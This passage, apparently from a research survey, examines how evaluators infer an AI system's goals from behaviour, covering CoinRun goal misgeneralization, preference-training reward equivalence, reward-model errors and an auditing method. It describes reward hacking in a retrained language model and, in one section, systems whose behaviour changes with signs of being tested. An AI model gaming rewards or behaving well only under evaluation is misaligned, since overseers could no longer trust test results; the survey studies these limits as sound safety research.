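An agent that ignores the coin still picks it up when the coin is in its path, so the results need a baseline. In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment on 50,000 test levels. Their trained agent got the coin in 59.13% of them, and a program that only moved or jumped to the right got it in 55.50%. The gap is small enough that it may come entirely from the trained agent's skill at avoiding hazards.

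A reward for touching the wall also fits the training levels. Langosco and colleagues separated it from a reward for moving right by building levels with an end wall that the agent could pass through. The agent reached the wall 114 times and carried on through it every time. However, its critic, the part that estimates future reward, gave its highest estimates just before the wall. An evaluator who inferred the agent's goal from the critic would have predicted the wrong behaviour.

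Armstrong and colleagues also tested a method, owned by their company, that keeps more than one candidate reward function. Their agent explored 50 levels where the coin had been moved, without receiving any reward. The method then produced two candidates that agreed on the training levels but not on the new ones. One version of the agent maximised the average of the two. For another version, a person looked at a picture representing each candidate and chose the right one.

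| Agent | Test levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Program that always heads right | 55.50% |
| Standard trained agent | 59.13% |
| Agent using the average of both candidates | 65.42% |
| Agent using the candidate a person chose | 71.70% |

One answer from a person gave the agent information that it could not have got from any number of the original training levels. The last agent still missed the coin in 28% of levels. Armstrong and colleagues don't report how well an agent trained on the real reward in such levels would do, so we can't tell how many of those misses come from a lack of skill.

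### How many informative levels training needs

Developers can also prevent the ambiguity by training on levels where the candidate reward functions disagree. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels greatly improved the results. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports a replication in which spreading the coins over the rightmost 20% of the level was enough for the agent to find coins anywhere.

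Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues explain in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) why a small share of such levels may not be enough. They call a level *non-distinguishing* if the proxy goal meets the aligned-set definition there, so that pursuing it perfectly loses nothing. Suppose returns run from 0 to 1 and 1% of training levels are distinguishing. An agent that pursues the proxy everywhere then loses at most 0.01 on average, so training that stops within 0.01 of the best possible score may produce that agent.

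Their alternative is to train the agent on the levels where its regret is highest. An agent that ignores the true goal has high regret exactly where the two goals require different behaviour, so those levels soon dominate its training. They prove that if an agent's worst-case regret is within ε of the lowest achievable, its regret is at most ε on any mix of the available levels. The proof assumes that the agent can observe which level it is in and that the reward is correct even in unusual levels.

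In two of three sets of mazes, standard training produced agents that pursued the proxy unless at least about 10% of levels distinguished it from the intended goal. In the third, 1% was enough. Training on high-regret levels usually needed far fewer. The strongest version, which could calculate the best possible score for each level, succeeded at every positive share tested, down to one level in 100,000. But a version that had to estimate the best score did worse than standard training in the most complex mazes. Selecting levels by regret also can't help if no available level distinguishes the goals and the program can't create new ones.

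### Goals left over from earlier training

To compute what a candidate reward predicts in new conditions, we need a behavioural model that still holds there. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, tested this with 108 agents trained to reach objects of a certain colour and shape in small mazes. They trained some agents on one object and others on two in succession, then ran each agent 100 times in each of 276 new mazes containing two objects.

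Brown and Young gave every object a score for each agent and assumed that the agent chose between two objects as a Boltzmann-rational agent would. Scores fitted to three quarters of the pairs correctly predicted the more frequent choice in 89.73% of the remaining pairs. Training did not require this consistency, because the agents had only ever had one object to pursue at a time. The noisy-optimiser model therefore works fairly well for these agents.

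The scores depended on the whole training history. Agents still favoured features of their first goal after training on a second. When the two goals shared a feature, reversing their order could change the final preferences significantly. An evaluator who knows only the latest training reward may therefore leave out candidate reward functions that earlier training made likely.

Training history could also help an evaluator set a prior over candidate reward functions, but a simple rule that holds for one system may not hold for another. Shape generally influenced Brown and Young's agents more than colour did. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line, then made it choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials, so colour influenced this agent more than shape did.

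### Rewards that preference training cannot separate

Developers often train language models on human preferences. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, describe the usual procedure. The developers start with a *reference model*, π_ref, which they have already trained on examples of good responses. People then compare pairs of responses to the same prompt, and the developers fit a reward r(x, y) for response y to prompt x, using the exponential formula for noisy comparisons. Finally, reinforcement learning increases the average reward minus a penalty for moving away from the reference model. If λ is the strength of the penalty, the optimal policy is

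π(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/λ) / Z(x),

where Z(x) makes the probabilities for each prompt add up to 1.

Adding a term f(x) that depends only on the prompt to the reward changes neither the comparisons nor the policy. The comparisons depend only on the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so f(x) cancels. In the policy, it multiplies both the numerator and Z(x) by exp(f(x)/λ), which also cancels. Rafailov and colleagues therefore treat rewards that differ only by such a term as equivalent. Their training method picks the reward in each equivalence class for which Z(x) = 1, namely λ log(π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)), so it does not need a separate reward model.

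The prompt-only term is potential shaping in an environment that ends after one step. The prompt is the state, its potential is −f(x), and the potential after the response is 0. We can use this to work out under which changes the equivalence still holds.

| Change | Do the two rewards still favour the same policy? |
|---|---|
| A stronger or weaker penalty | Yes |
| A different reference model | Yes |
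| A different mix of prompts | Yes |
| A filter that blocks some responses | Yes |
| An extra penalty for certain responses | Yes |
| Responses that influence later prompts | No |
| A rule that withholds responses below a fixed score | No |

In the first five rows, f(x) adds the same amount to the score of every response to a given prompt. Every policy the network can represent therefore gains the same amount, so f(x) doesn't change which of them scores best, even if the network is too small to represent the optimal policy.

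In a conversation, a response can affect what the user asks next. Suppose a full answer earns 1 and ends the conversation, while half an answer earns 0.4 and leads to a follow-up question, where the best response earns 0.5. Without discounting, the full answer is better, with a total of 1 against 0.9. If every response to a follow-up question earned 2 more, comparisons between responses to the same prompt could not reveal the change, but the total for giving half an answer would rise to 2.9. A model trained on this reward over whole conversations would learn to hold information back.

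Some developers set the average reward for each prompt to zero. This fixes f(x), the part of the reward that depends only on the prompt, but it is a convention, since the comparisons don't show that people value all prompts equally. Swapping one reward function for another that fits the same comparisons therefore can't change whether the reward ranks the responses to each prompt as people do, but it can change whether the reward favours follow-up questions.

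These results also assume that the evaluator knows the reference model. For any finished model π and any reward r′, π would be the optimal policy for r′ if the reference model had been proportional to π(y | x) exp(−r′(x, y)/λ). An outsider who sees only the finished model therefore can't use this theory to rule out any reward.

### Accurate rewards that fail under optimisation

The equivalence class describes what unlimited comparisons would leave undetermined. Real comparisons cover only some of the responses a model could give, and training may push the model towards the others. Fluri and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* that for a fixed distribution of data, a low enough average error in the learned reward guarantees low regret. But for any fixed error above zero, some realistic distributions allow high regret.

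The assistant program illustrates both results, with H = (1, 0.9, −10) for finishing a task, asking for help and deleting files. Suppose file deletion makes up one in 10,000 of the training examples, and the learned reward is (1, 0.9, 2). The learned reward is wrong by 12 on deletion and correct elsewhere, so the average error is 12/10,000 = 0.0012, yet its optimal policy always deletes files. An average error below 0.0011 would have ruled this out, because deletion can become the best action only if the errors on deletion and finishing add up to at least 11. If deletion were ten times rarer in the data, the average error would have to be ten times smaller to give the same guarantee.

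Fluri and colleagues show that penalties for moving away from a reference model don't remove the problem. Suppose the reference model finishes the task 60% of the time, deletes files in 0.01% of steps and otherwise asks for help. Training on the faulty reward raises the deletion rate to only about 0.03% when the penalty's weight, λ, is 1, but to 75% when λ is 0.1.

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, measured how well a reward model's accuracy predicts the results of training. They created ten reward models by reversing different shares of the preferences in the training data, then treated each in turn as the true reward and the others as imperfect copies of it. The rank correlation between a copy's accuracy and the performance of the resulting policy was 0.753 when the policy picked the highest-scoring of several responses, and 0.610 after reinforcement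 learning. Copies with similar accuracy could lead to quite different regret. Testing with more responses per prompt improved the prediction.

One reason is that accuracy measures only whether the reward model puts two responses in the right order. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that training with a more accurate reward model can improve the true reward much more slowly than training with a less accurate one, and that such pairs exist for almost any two levels of accuracy. The slower reward model gives nearly equal scores to the responses that the language model tends to produce at the start of training.

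Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, found that optimisation can turn a reasonable proxy into a harmful one. In a traffic simulator, higher average speed goes with shorter journeys when cars behave like human drivers. But when they trained a policy to maximise average speed, journeys became longer than under the original, human-like policy. The same happened in simulations of pandemic control and blood glucose regulation, and in a language model trained on feedback. They also proved that keeping the new policy close enough to the original can guarantee an improvement in the true reward, and that a stronger correlation between proxy and true reward allows a weaker restriction. They measure closeness by the situations a policy reaches as well as its actions.

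### Auditing a detoxified model

The reward in CoinRun was correct and the agents still ran past the coin, so even a perfect reward model would not show what a trained network pursues. In *The Alignment Auditor*, Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025) instead infer a reward from the trained model's responses. They first used reinforcement learning to make language models less toxic, with a toxicity classifier supplying the reward. The original models gave toxic responses to roughly 12 to 26% of a set of high-risk prompts, and most of the trained models did so for 2% or less. Because they had chosen the training reward, they could compare it with the reward they inferred.

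For each prompt, the auditor takes one response from the detoxified model and one from the original, and treats the first as preferred. It assumes the reward is a weighted sum of features of the response, which it extracts from a language model's internal activations. It starts with a broad prior over the weights and updates it in five rounds, using each round's posterior as the next round's prior.

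This procedure is closely related to the formula for preference training. Given one response from each model, the odds that the first came from the detoxified model depend only on the ratio π/π_ref for each response, where π_ref is the original model. The reward that predicts these odds perfectly is log(π/π_ref), plus any term that depends only on the prompt. If training reached its optimum, this is the training reward divided by λ, so a sufficiently flexible auditor could recover the training reward up to its scale and a prompt-only term. A weighted sum of fixed features may only approximate it. With the one-billion-parameter Llama-3.2-1B, the inferred reward identified the detoxified response in about 75% of pairs.

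Bou and colleagues measured how far the distribution had narrowed using the log-determinant of its covariance matrix, which falls as the volume of plausible weights shrinks. The log-determinant was −196 after inference in a single round and −897 after five rounds, while accuracy barely changed (76.0% and 75.2%). They conclude that updating in rounds makes the reward much more identifiable.

The auditor also flags unfamiliar inputs by calculating how much a response's reward varies across the posterior. In one test, the researchers inserted irrelevant keywords into some prompts and tried to identify the affected responses. On a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1, the variance of the inferred reward reached 0.86 to 0.88, compared with 0.55 to 0.58 for an ordinary toxicity score.

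The final check was to retrain the original Llama model using the posterior's average reward. The reward from the first round led to reward hacking, in which the model avoided toxic words by producing fragments such as "Edit. And". With rewards from later rounds, it wrote fluent text and became about as non-toxic as a model trained directly on the classifier.

### What a narrower posterior can show

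The fall from −196 to −897 looks large partly because the model has so many weights. If there is one weight for each of the 2,048 activations in a layer of Llama-3.2-1B, the typical standard deviation shrinks by only about 16%. Bou and colleagues also report −1,285 for an eight-billion-parameter model, which is a tighter posterior overall but a wider one per weight, because that model has twice as many activations per layer.

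It is also unclear why five rounds should narrow the posterior more than one. Exact Bayesian updating gives the same result whether the data arrive all at once or in parts. If both versions used the same data, the difference must come from the approximation. If the single round used less data, the comparison shows only that more data narrows the posterior.

The statistical model guarantees some narrowing of the posterior whatever the data. Each comparison reduces the uncertainty in proportion to p(1 − p), where p is the predicted probability of the observed preference. This quantity is never negative, so a fully optimised posterior can't become wider from one round to the next. Under this model, widening could only show that the optimisation had failed, although Bou and colleagues treat it as a warning of conflicting data. With enough data, preferences assigned by coin toss would narrow the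 posterior even more than real ones, because p would stay near one half, where p(1 − p) is largest.

The approximation can also hide the ambiguity that the audit is meant to measure, because it treats the weights as independent. Suppose the cleaning robot's reward has one weight for sweeping and another for a clean room. In the old room the two features always occur together, so the data determine only the sum of their weights. If each weight has a prior standard deviation of 1, and the data carry 99 times as much information about each weight as the prior does, the approximation gives a posterior standard deviation of 0.1 for both. The true value is still about 0.7, because raising one weight and lowering the other by the same amount changes no prediction. An evaluator using the approximation would be confident that the robot values sweeping and cleanliness equally, even though the evidence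 can't separate them.

The warnings about unfamiliar inputs also depend on the features. For a weighted sum, the variance of the reward automatically grows as the features move away from their average, so a high correlation between this variance and distance from the training data is almost inevitable. Bou and colleagues report a correlation of 0.989. The keyword test is better evidence that the warnings are useful, but an input that differs only in ways the features don't capture will not trigger a warning.

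A narrow posterior therefore supports a determinate verdict only if the features can express every serious candidate reward and the method preserves uncertainty about features that occur together. Bou and colleagues acknowledge that their results depend on the features and that a linear reward is restrictive. Retraining gives stronger evidence, since it tests what happens when a model optimises the inferred reward, but Bou and colleagues retrained only on the average reward from each posterior. An evaluator could draw several rewards from the posterior, train a model on each and compare the results on new kinds of prompts. If the models behaved differently, the verdict would still depend on which reward the evaluator picked.

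### When behaviour depends on signs of testing

Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, drops the assumption that a system behaves the same way whether or not it is being evaluated, and lets its behaviour depend on any signal that correlates with evaluation, such as prompt style. The system doesn't need to recognise that it is being tested.

The theorem assumes that the evaluator sees only a finite set of possible interactions, that the system's policy may depend on the signal, and that two hypotheses about the system agree on every interaction in the evaluation but differ elsewhere. Any record then has the same probability under both hypotheses, so no test based on such records can tell them apart. An evaluator who observes good behaviour can therefore narrow the hypotheses only to those that predict it.

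The conclusion follows almost immediately from the third assumption, so its practical importance depends on whether that assumption holds for real systems. Language models are flexible enough to make it plausible, and Santos-Grueiro demonstrates that a small language model can behave differently depending on how openly the context signals an evaluation. Even asking every possible question during an evaluation would not be enough, because a system that responds to such signals could answer the same question differently in ordinary use.

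Santos-Grueiro illustrates the theorem with an agent that has to cross a bridge over lava. The bridge has guardrails in all 1,000 evaluation layouts, but only half the time in ordinary use. One possible agent always crosses safely, another relies on the guardrails and fails without them, and a third takes a risky shortcut when they are missing. All three cross safely throughout the evaluation, so the evaluator can't tell from the record whether the agent is aligned or, if it isn't, whether it is fragile or pursuing another objective.

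The amount of information in the signal limits how much behaviour can change. Let I be the mutual information, in nats, between what the system observes and whether it is being evaluated, with both conditions equally likely. The probability of any kind of action can differ between evaluation and ordinary use by at most √(2I). If the guardrails are the only signal, I is about 0.22 and this bound is 66 percentage points, but the largest possible difference is 50 points because the guardrails are missing only half the time.

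Evaluators can lower this limit by making tests more like ordinary use, but a strong guarantee requires a very close match. To keep the difference below one percentage point, the value of I must be no more than 0.00005. Everything the system observes counts towards I, including the tasks themselves, so the system can also recognise ordinary use from a task that never appears in the evaluation. Santos-Grueiro concludes that distinguishing between the remaining hypotheses would require evidence beyond the system's inputs and outputs, such as information about its internal workings.

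## Systems that run on heuristics instead of a reward

The methods so far assume that a system turns some reward into actions in a known way. A trained network may instead be a bundle of habits, each triggered by a particular context, such as sweeping when dust is visible and returning to the charger when the battery is low. An evaluator can still describe this system as maximising some reward, because a reward for doing whatever the system does fits any behaviour. But the maximising is then part of the evaluator's description, just as the reward is. The evaluator therefore has to consider pairs of a reward and a way of pursuing it, and the verdict is stable only if it is the same for every pair that fits the behaviour.

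### Every reward fits every policy

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) represent the way an agent pursues a reward as a *planner*, a function p that takes a reward R and returns a policy. The planner includes all the agent's biases and mistakes. A pair (p, R) is *compatible* with a policy π if p(R) = π. They were thinking of human behaviour, but the definitions apply equally to a program.

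Their first theorem is that for any policy and any reward, some planner leads from one to the other. The proof is a single step: let the planner ignore the reward and always return π. They also list three pairs that fit any policy with one definite action in each state:

- a planner that ignores its reward, with a reward of 0 everywhere
- a planner that takes the action with the highest immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for whatever the policy does and 0 for anything else
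- a planner that takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, with the negative of that reward

More generally, if a pair (p, R) is compatible, so is (−p, −R), where −p reverses the sign of the reward and then plans as p does. A perfect maximiser of R therefore has the same policy as a perfect minimiser of −R.

Suppose a backup program can keep or delete a file. H is 1 for keeping it and −1 for deleting it, and the program always keeps it.

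| Planner | Reward (keep, delete) | Behaviour | Does the reward rank policies as H does? | STARC distance from H |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takes the action with the highest reward | (1, −1) | Always keeps | Yes | 0 |
| Takes the action with the lowest reward | (−1, 1) | Always keeps | No, it reverses the ranking | 1 |
| Keeps files whatever the reward | (0, 0) | Always keeps | No | 0.5 |

Depending on which reward we attribute to the program, the verdict on that reward can range from perfect agreement to complete opposition, even though the program's behaviour is identical. Observing the program in more environments cannot show whether it maximises a reward or minimises the negative of that reward, because both would make the same choice everywhere.

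For the same reason, an evaluator who keeps the planner and the reward together will predict the right behaviour with either the original pair or its mirror image. The danger arises when someone separates the reward from its planner and uses it elsewhere. For example, a developer who trained an ordinary maximiser on the reward (−1, 1) would get a program that deletes every file.

Armstrong and Mindermann use a result by Tom Everitt and colleagues to show that if nothing is known about the planner, any way of acting on the agent's behalf has at least half the largest possible regret under some compatible reward. With two actions and rewards between −1 and 1, the largest regret is 2 per step, and choosing by coin toss limits it to 1.

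### Why simplicity does not pick out the intended pair

A preference for simple explanations does not exclude a minimiser of −R, however contrived it sounds. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an object's complexity by the length of the shortest program that produces it, known as its *Kolmogorov complexity*. Applying p to R gives π, so a short addition turns a program for any compatible pair into a program for the policy. Another short addition turns a program for the policy into a program for any of the three pairs listed above. Each of those pairs is therefore at most slightly more complex than the simplest compatible pair. The mirror image of the intended pair needs only two extra minus signs.

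The argument depends on using a reasonable programming language, in which operations such as finding a maximum or reversing a sign are short. Someone could design a language in which the intended pair is a single character, but they would have to know the intended pair first. Counting running time as well as length does not help identify that pair. Limiting the complexity of only the planner or only the reward does not help either, since the zero reward and the planner that looks one step ahead are both very simple. Requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex would exclude the three pairs, but not mixtures that use one of them in some states and another in the rest.

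Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that for people the intended pair is much longer than the degenerate ones, because it has to specify the strength of every bias. They mention an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods. A full account of a person's planner would have to explain why the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine.

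This conjecture is less convincing for a machine that plans. If a chess program searches for moves that maximise a score, the shortest program for its policy probably contains that search and that score. The pair with a zero reward is equally short only because its planner contains both the search and the score. Choosing the shortest program then gives the right program and leaves open only which part to call the reward. For a bundle of habits, though, the shortest program may be a list of the habits, with no part that could reasonably be called a reward.

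### Assumptions and code that could separate the pairs

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs *normative assumptions* about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. Observation alone cannot supply them. People seem to share many of these assumptions, which would explain why they often agree about what someone else wants.

Reading an agent's code may also help distinguish between rewards that fit the same behaviour. In one example, Alice is playing poker and holds a hand that only one unlikely pair of cards could beat. Her opponent, Bob, has been playing very confidently. Alice calls instead of folding. If she wants money, she is judging by the cards and expects to win. If she wants to flatter Bob by letting him win, she is judging by his confidence and expects to lose. Both possible rewards explain the call, even though they are exact opposites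 here.

Suppose a poker program playing against Bob estimates its chance of winning from the cards and calls when the estimate is above one half. Its goal appears to be to win money. If the program instead estimates that chance from Bob's behaviour and calls when the estimate is below one half, its goal appears to be for Bob to win. These interpretations are right only if the program's variables represent what their names suggest. A neural network's activations have no names, so researchers must establish what they represent before inferring the network's goal this way.

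A third approach is to learn the planner from data. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019) reports that this might work if the learned planner stays close to optimal. That requirement is a normative assumption, and it excludes minimisers from the start. The algorithms also rely on the agent having the same bias in many tasks. An agent that runs on a bundle of habits could easily fail this condition, because a habit that looks like impatience in one context need not appear in another.

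### How much error in the planner is tolerable

An evaluator who settles on a planner will probably get it slightly wrong. Skalse and Abate found that assuming a Boltzmann-rational agent leaves some room for error, provided the dynamics and discount factor are right. A wrong noise level does not affect the inferred ranking of policies, even if the noise varies with the reward (Theorem 57). The evaluator also infers the right optimal policies for any agent that takes every action sometimes and the best ones most often (Theorem 56).

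That condition on the agent is weak, but it excludes some standard models. A maximum causal entropy agent gets a bonus for randomness, so it may prefer a worse option that leaves it more choices. Suppose it can end the episode for a reward of 1 or enter a room for a reward of 0. In the room it picks one of ten actions, each with a reward of 0, and the episode ends. With γ = 0.9 and the standard noise level, the bonus makes the room worth 0.9 × ln 10, or about 2.07, and the agent enters it 75% of the time. An evaluator who assumed the agent was Boltzmann-rational would conclude that the room is the better option.

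An evaluator who assumes the agent is a perfect optimiser that uses every optimal action has no such leeway. The optimal policies the evaluator infers are guaranteed to be right only if the agent fits that assumption exactly (Theorem 58), because the evaluator mistakes any suboptimal action the agent takes for an optimal one.

Even a tiny error in the policy can lead the evaluator to infer a very different reward. By Theorem 72, if small changes in the reward produce small changes in the policy, as they do for both kinds of noisy optimiser, then some almost identical policies come from rewards whose STARC distance is close to 1. At the standard noise level, an agent with a reward of 0.001 for one action and 0 for another takes the first action 50.025% of the time, or 49.975% if the rewards are swapped. The evaluator would need about 11 million observations to tell these opposite rewards apart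 with 95% reliability.

Excluding small rewards does not solve the problem (Theorem 84). The rewards (10.0005, 9.9995) and (9.9995, 10.0005) are large, but they equal the previous pair plus a constant, apart from negligible rounding, and lead to the same two policies. Requiring both a minimum and a maximum difference in reward between good and bad actions would help. Without a maximum, an agent may take its best action so reliably that its mistakes don't show how it ranks the others.

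Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, show that small errors in the model of a person's behaviour can cause arbitrarily large errors in the inferred reward. But they also identify conditions, which they consider reasonable, under which the error in the reward grows only in proportion to the error in the model. Mistakes about the noise level can do even less damage. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* gives a bound on the resulting loss that grows with the square of the relative mistake, so halving the mistake cuts the bound to a quarter.

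Systematic errors are more worrying than small ones. *Human irrationality* (2021) compares inference that uses the right model of an irrational agent with inference that always assumes Boltzmann rationality. In simulations, using the wrong model mattered far more than which irrationality the agent had. For example, an agent on a grid that looks at most four steps ahead may walk to a nearby reward because it cannot see a larger one further away. An observer who assumes the agent sees the whole grid will conclude that the distant reward is not much better.

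The evaluator can also be wrong about the agent's options. If a shopper buys a product in flashy packaging because they can't judge the cheaper one, an observer who doesn't know this may infer that the shopper likes flashy packaging. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) shows that, in the worst case, this kind of mistake makes the best available choice look like the worst and pushes the inference towards the opposite of the true reward.

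### When the right reward leads to the wrong behaviour

Some planners change their preferences simply because time passes. Exponential discounting is the only kind that never has this effect. Under *hyperbolic* discounting, a reward t steps away has weight 1/(1 + kt), where k measures impatience. Many behavioural scientists think this describes people better than exponential discounting does.

In an example from *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, an agent with k = 1 can buy a gym membership for a reward of −1 or go home for 0. If it buys, it can either exercise for −16 and then enjoy the benefits for 30, or go home for 0. Before buying, the full plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, so it is better than going home. After buying, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so going home is better.

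An agent can deal with this conflict in three ways. The last column shows how each scores under an H that has the same rewards as the agent but a discount factor of 0.9.

| Planner | Behaviour | Human return |
|---|---|---|
| Resolute: keeps to its original plan | Buys and exercises | 8.9 |
| Naive: makes a new plan at each step and expects to keep to it | Buys and goes home | −1 |
| Sophisticated: allows for its later change of mind | Goes home at once | 0 |

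All three agents satisfy R = H, the strictest definition of alignment, but only one behaves as people want. An evaluator who assumed exponential discounting would also misread the naive agent. If going home is worth 0 from anywhere, the evaluator could explain the purchase only by concluding that an unused membership costs the agent nothing, when it actually costs 1.

Skalse and Abate prove that this is a general problem for noisy versions of the three planners in environments that always end within a fixed number of steps. Even knowing the agent's full policy does not rule out rewards that have different optimal policies under exponential discounting, unless the agent's weight for the next step equals γ (Theorem 9). The hyperbolic agent's weight is 1/2, so its behaviour does not determine which policy is optimal at γ = 0.9. The only other condition on the environment is that the agent's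 actions affect which state comes next at some point before the end. Even when the next-step weight equals γ, the problem can remain in some environments because later weights can still differ (Theorem 8).

### Habits do not make new plans

A fixed policy behaves as before in familiar states, like the robot that kept following the rule "always sweep" after its brush jammed. The choice between rewards that fit the same behaviour therefore matters only if the system makes a new plan or is trained further.

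An agent always presses "right" on the slippery grid described earlier, where a move to the right may also drift diagonally. Two rewards fit this behaviour. The *rightward reward* gives 1 for any step to the right. The *diagonal reward* gives −1 for a straight step to the right and 2 for a diagonal one. Both reverse the sign for steps to the left and give 0 for steps straight up or down. H is the rightward reward, and γ = 0.9. The table shows which button each kind of agent presses after the dynamics change, assuming that a planner knows the new dynamics.

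| Grid | Planner with the rightward reward | Planner with the diagonal reward | Fixed habit | Human return of the habit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slippery | Right | Right | Right | 10 |
| Reliable | Right | Left | Right | 10 |
| Reliable, with left and right swapped | Left | Right | Right | −10 |
| Reliable, with every direction turned 90 degrees clockwise | Up | Down | Right | 0 |

The habit matches the rightward reward on the reliable grid, the diagonal reward when left and right are swapped, and neither when the directions turn. Skalse and Abate's theorem about changed dynamics still holds, but it doesn't make the habit's behaviour or its human return uncertain.

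A reward for pressing "right" itself would correctly predict the habit in every row, but the evaluator would learn nothing new from it because it only restates the policy.

More training brings the ambiguity back. If developers train the agent on the grid with swapped controls, it learns to press "left" under the rightward reward and to keep pressing "right" under the diagonal reward. What it learns then depends on the reward in the training code, which the developers can read, although earlier habits may persist.

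A network whose weights no longer change is always a fixed habit only if "state" means everything the network receives as input. A network with a memory of its recent moves can detect that pressing "right" moved it left, and that experience may be unlike anything in its training. A language model can use a description of the new controls to determine what to press. Both networks have fixed policies over complete histories, but they can behave like planners on the grid.

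Arghal and colleagues tested a language model in mazes that they reflected, rotated and transposed, and they also swapped the start with the goal. None of these changes made a statistically significant difference to how well the model navigated, whereas an agent with a habit of going right would have failed in many of the new layouts. When a key opened a door on the way to the goal, the model collected it in every run. When they removed the door, the model usually left the key alone. A simple habit of collecting keys would have continued, so the model mostly adapted, perhaps with some habit left over. These experiments do not show whether it would adapt as well in less familiar tasks.

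### Whether there is a goal to be right about

If a system has no explicit reward, it is unclear what would make one ascription of a reward correct. One approach is to measure how well a goal predicts the system's behaviour. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) takes a possible utility function and, for each average utility an agent could achieve, finds the most random policy with that average. These policies cover all levels of competence. The system's score is the accuracy of the policy that best predicts its actions. Random behaviour scores lowest, and uniquely optimal behaviour scores highest.

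This score measures a real property of behaviour, but it cannot distinguish between reward functions in the same equivalence class. On the slippery grid, always pressing "right" gets the top score for both the rightward reward and the diagonal reward, because it is the only optimal policy under each. Any utility function and its negative also get the same score, because both give the same set of policies. Always pressing "right" therefore still gets the top score for the rightward reward when left and right are swapped, even though it is now the worst possible action at every step. When the directions turn 90 degrees, its score falls to the minimum. An evaluator could fix the sign problem by considering only policies that do better than chance, but this is again a normative assumption.

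Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that no measure of goal-directedness can be objective. In their view, a score shows how well a system fits the model someone has chosen for it, and several ascriptions of goals can be equally valid if each predicts well in its own context.

Their most persuasive argument concerns how finely to describe a goal. A mouse that runs towards cheese may want that piece, any cheese, or just relief from hunger, and the list has no natural end. They also point out that measures designed for a single agent fail when agents respond to one another. If two mice compete for the cheese, one may move away from it as a bluff, so to predict either mouse you have to model what it expects the other to do, and the calculations quickly become intractable.

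Some of their other examples are weaker. In one, a mouse is in a maze without cheese, so wandering at random is as good a way to get cheese as any other. But *Measuring Goal-Directedness* gives a score of zero when a system cannot affect the utility in question, which seems right.

Rajcic and Søgaard are equally doubtful about finding goals inside a network. Different networks can pursue the same goal by different mechanisms, and part of a goal may lie outside the system. For example, a mouse that looks only for something yellow may still find cheese reliably. In an experiment, they trained up to 1,000 small networks on one of two classification tasks, then tried to tell from the weights which task each network had learned. Their classifiers did no better than chance. This is weak evidence about larger agents, because the experiment used raw weights and very simple tasks. Arghal and colleagues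 decoded a rough map from their language model's activations, including approximate positions for the agent and the goal. They found that the model's moves were broadly consistent with this map, but a system can represent where a goal is without valuing it.

The two sides disagree mainly about what successful prediction shows. Rajcic and Søgaard accept that measures of goal-directedness can be useful tools if researchers are open about their assumptions. Their opponents need not believe that a network contains a goal as a separate part. In the grid, the rightward and diagonal rewards describe the agent equally well until the floor changes. If the agent then makes a new plan and presses "left", only the diagonal reward has predicted it. Some ascriptions are therefore better than others, even if none is uniquely correct. But no such test can distinguish a reward from its mirror image, and it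 is hard to see what fact an evaluator could be missing about those pairs.

### Judging a system without a reward

The simplest option is to score the policy by H, as the definition based on good enough policies does. This works for both habits and planners, and swapping one pair for another cannot change the result. Rajcic and Søgaard's proposal is similar. They would observe systems in realistic simulations, with other agents present, instead of trying to detect goals. They acknowledge that a simulation may become outdated as people find new uses for AI systems. An average score also hides rare failures. Suppose the assistant program finishes its task on most steps, for a human reward of 1, but deletes files when the disk is nearly full, for −10. If the disk is nearly full on one step in 1,000, the program averages 0.989 and looks almost perfect. In an office where the disk is nearly full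 on one step in five, it averages −1.2.

Judging each habit in its own context would reveal the problem. The habit of finishing tasks costs nothing, and the habit of deleting files costs 11 each time it operates. The evaluator can then predict the loss in any office from how often the disk fills up. In general, the policy's total loss is exactly the sum of the losses from its individual actions:

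V\*(s) − V^π(s) = E[Σₜ γᵗ (V\*(sₜ) − Q\*(sₜ, aₜ))].

Here V\* is the best possible return by H, Q\* is the return from taking one action and behaving perfectly afterwards, and the average is over what the system does from state s. Each term is attributed to the habit that produced that action.

Habits can still interact. Suppose one habit moves old files to a temporary folder when the disk fills up, and another empties that folder every night. Emptying the folder is harmless until the first habit puts valuable files there. The formula assigns the loss to the emptying, since someone could have moved the files back until then, but an evaluator who tested the two habits separately would miss the problem. The evaluator therefore needs to know which contexts arise when all the habits operate together. It can also be hard to identify the habits of a large network.

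When nobody knows what the system would do in a context it may meet, the evaluator should withhold the verdict for that context, much as the unanimity rule returns "indeterminate" when candidates disagree. The verdicts for other contexts need not change. The agent that always presses "right" is aligned on the reliable grid and misaligned when the controls are swapped, even if the question of which reward it pursues has no answer. If someone adds a room the agent has never entered, its record on the grid doesn't show what it would press there.
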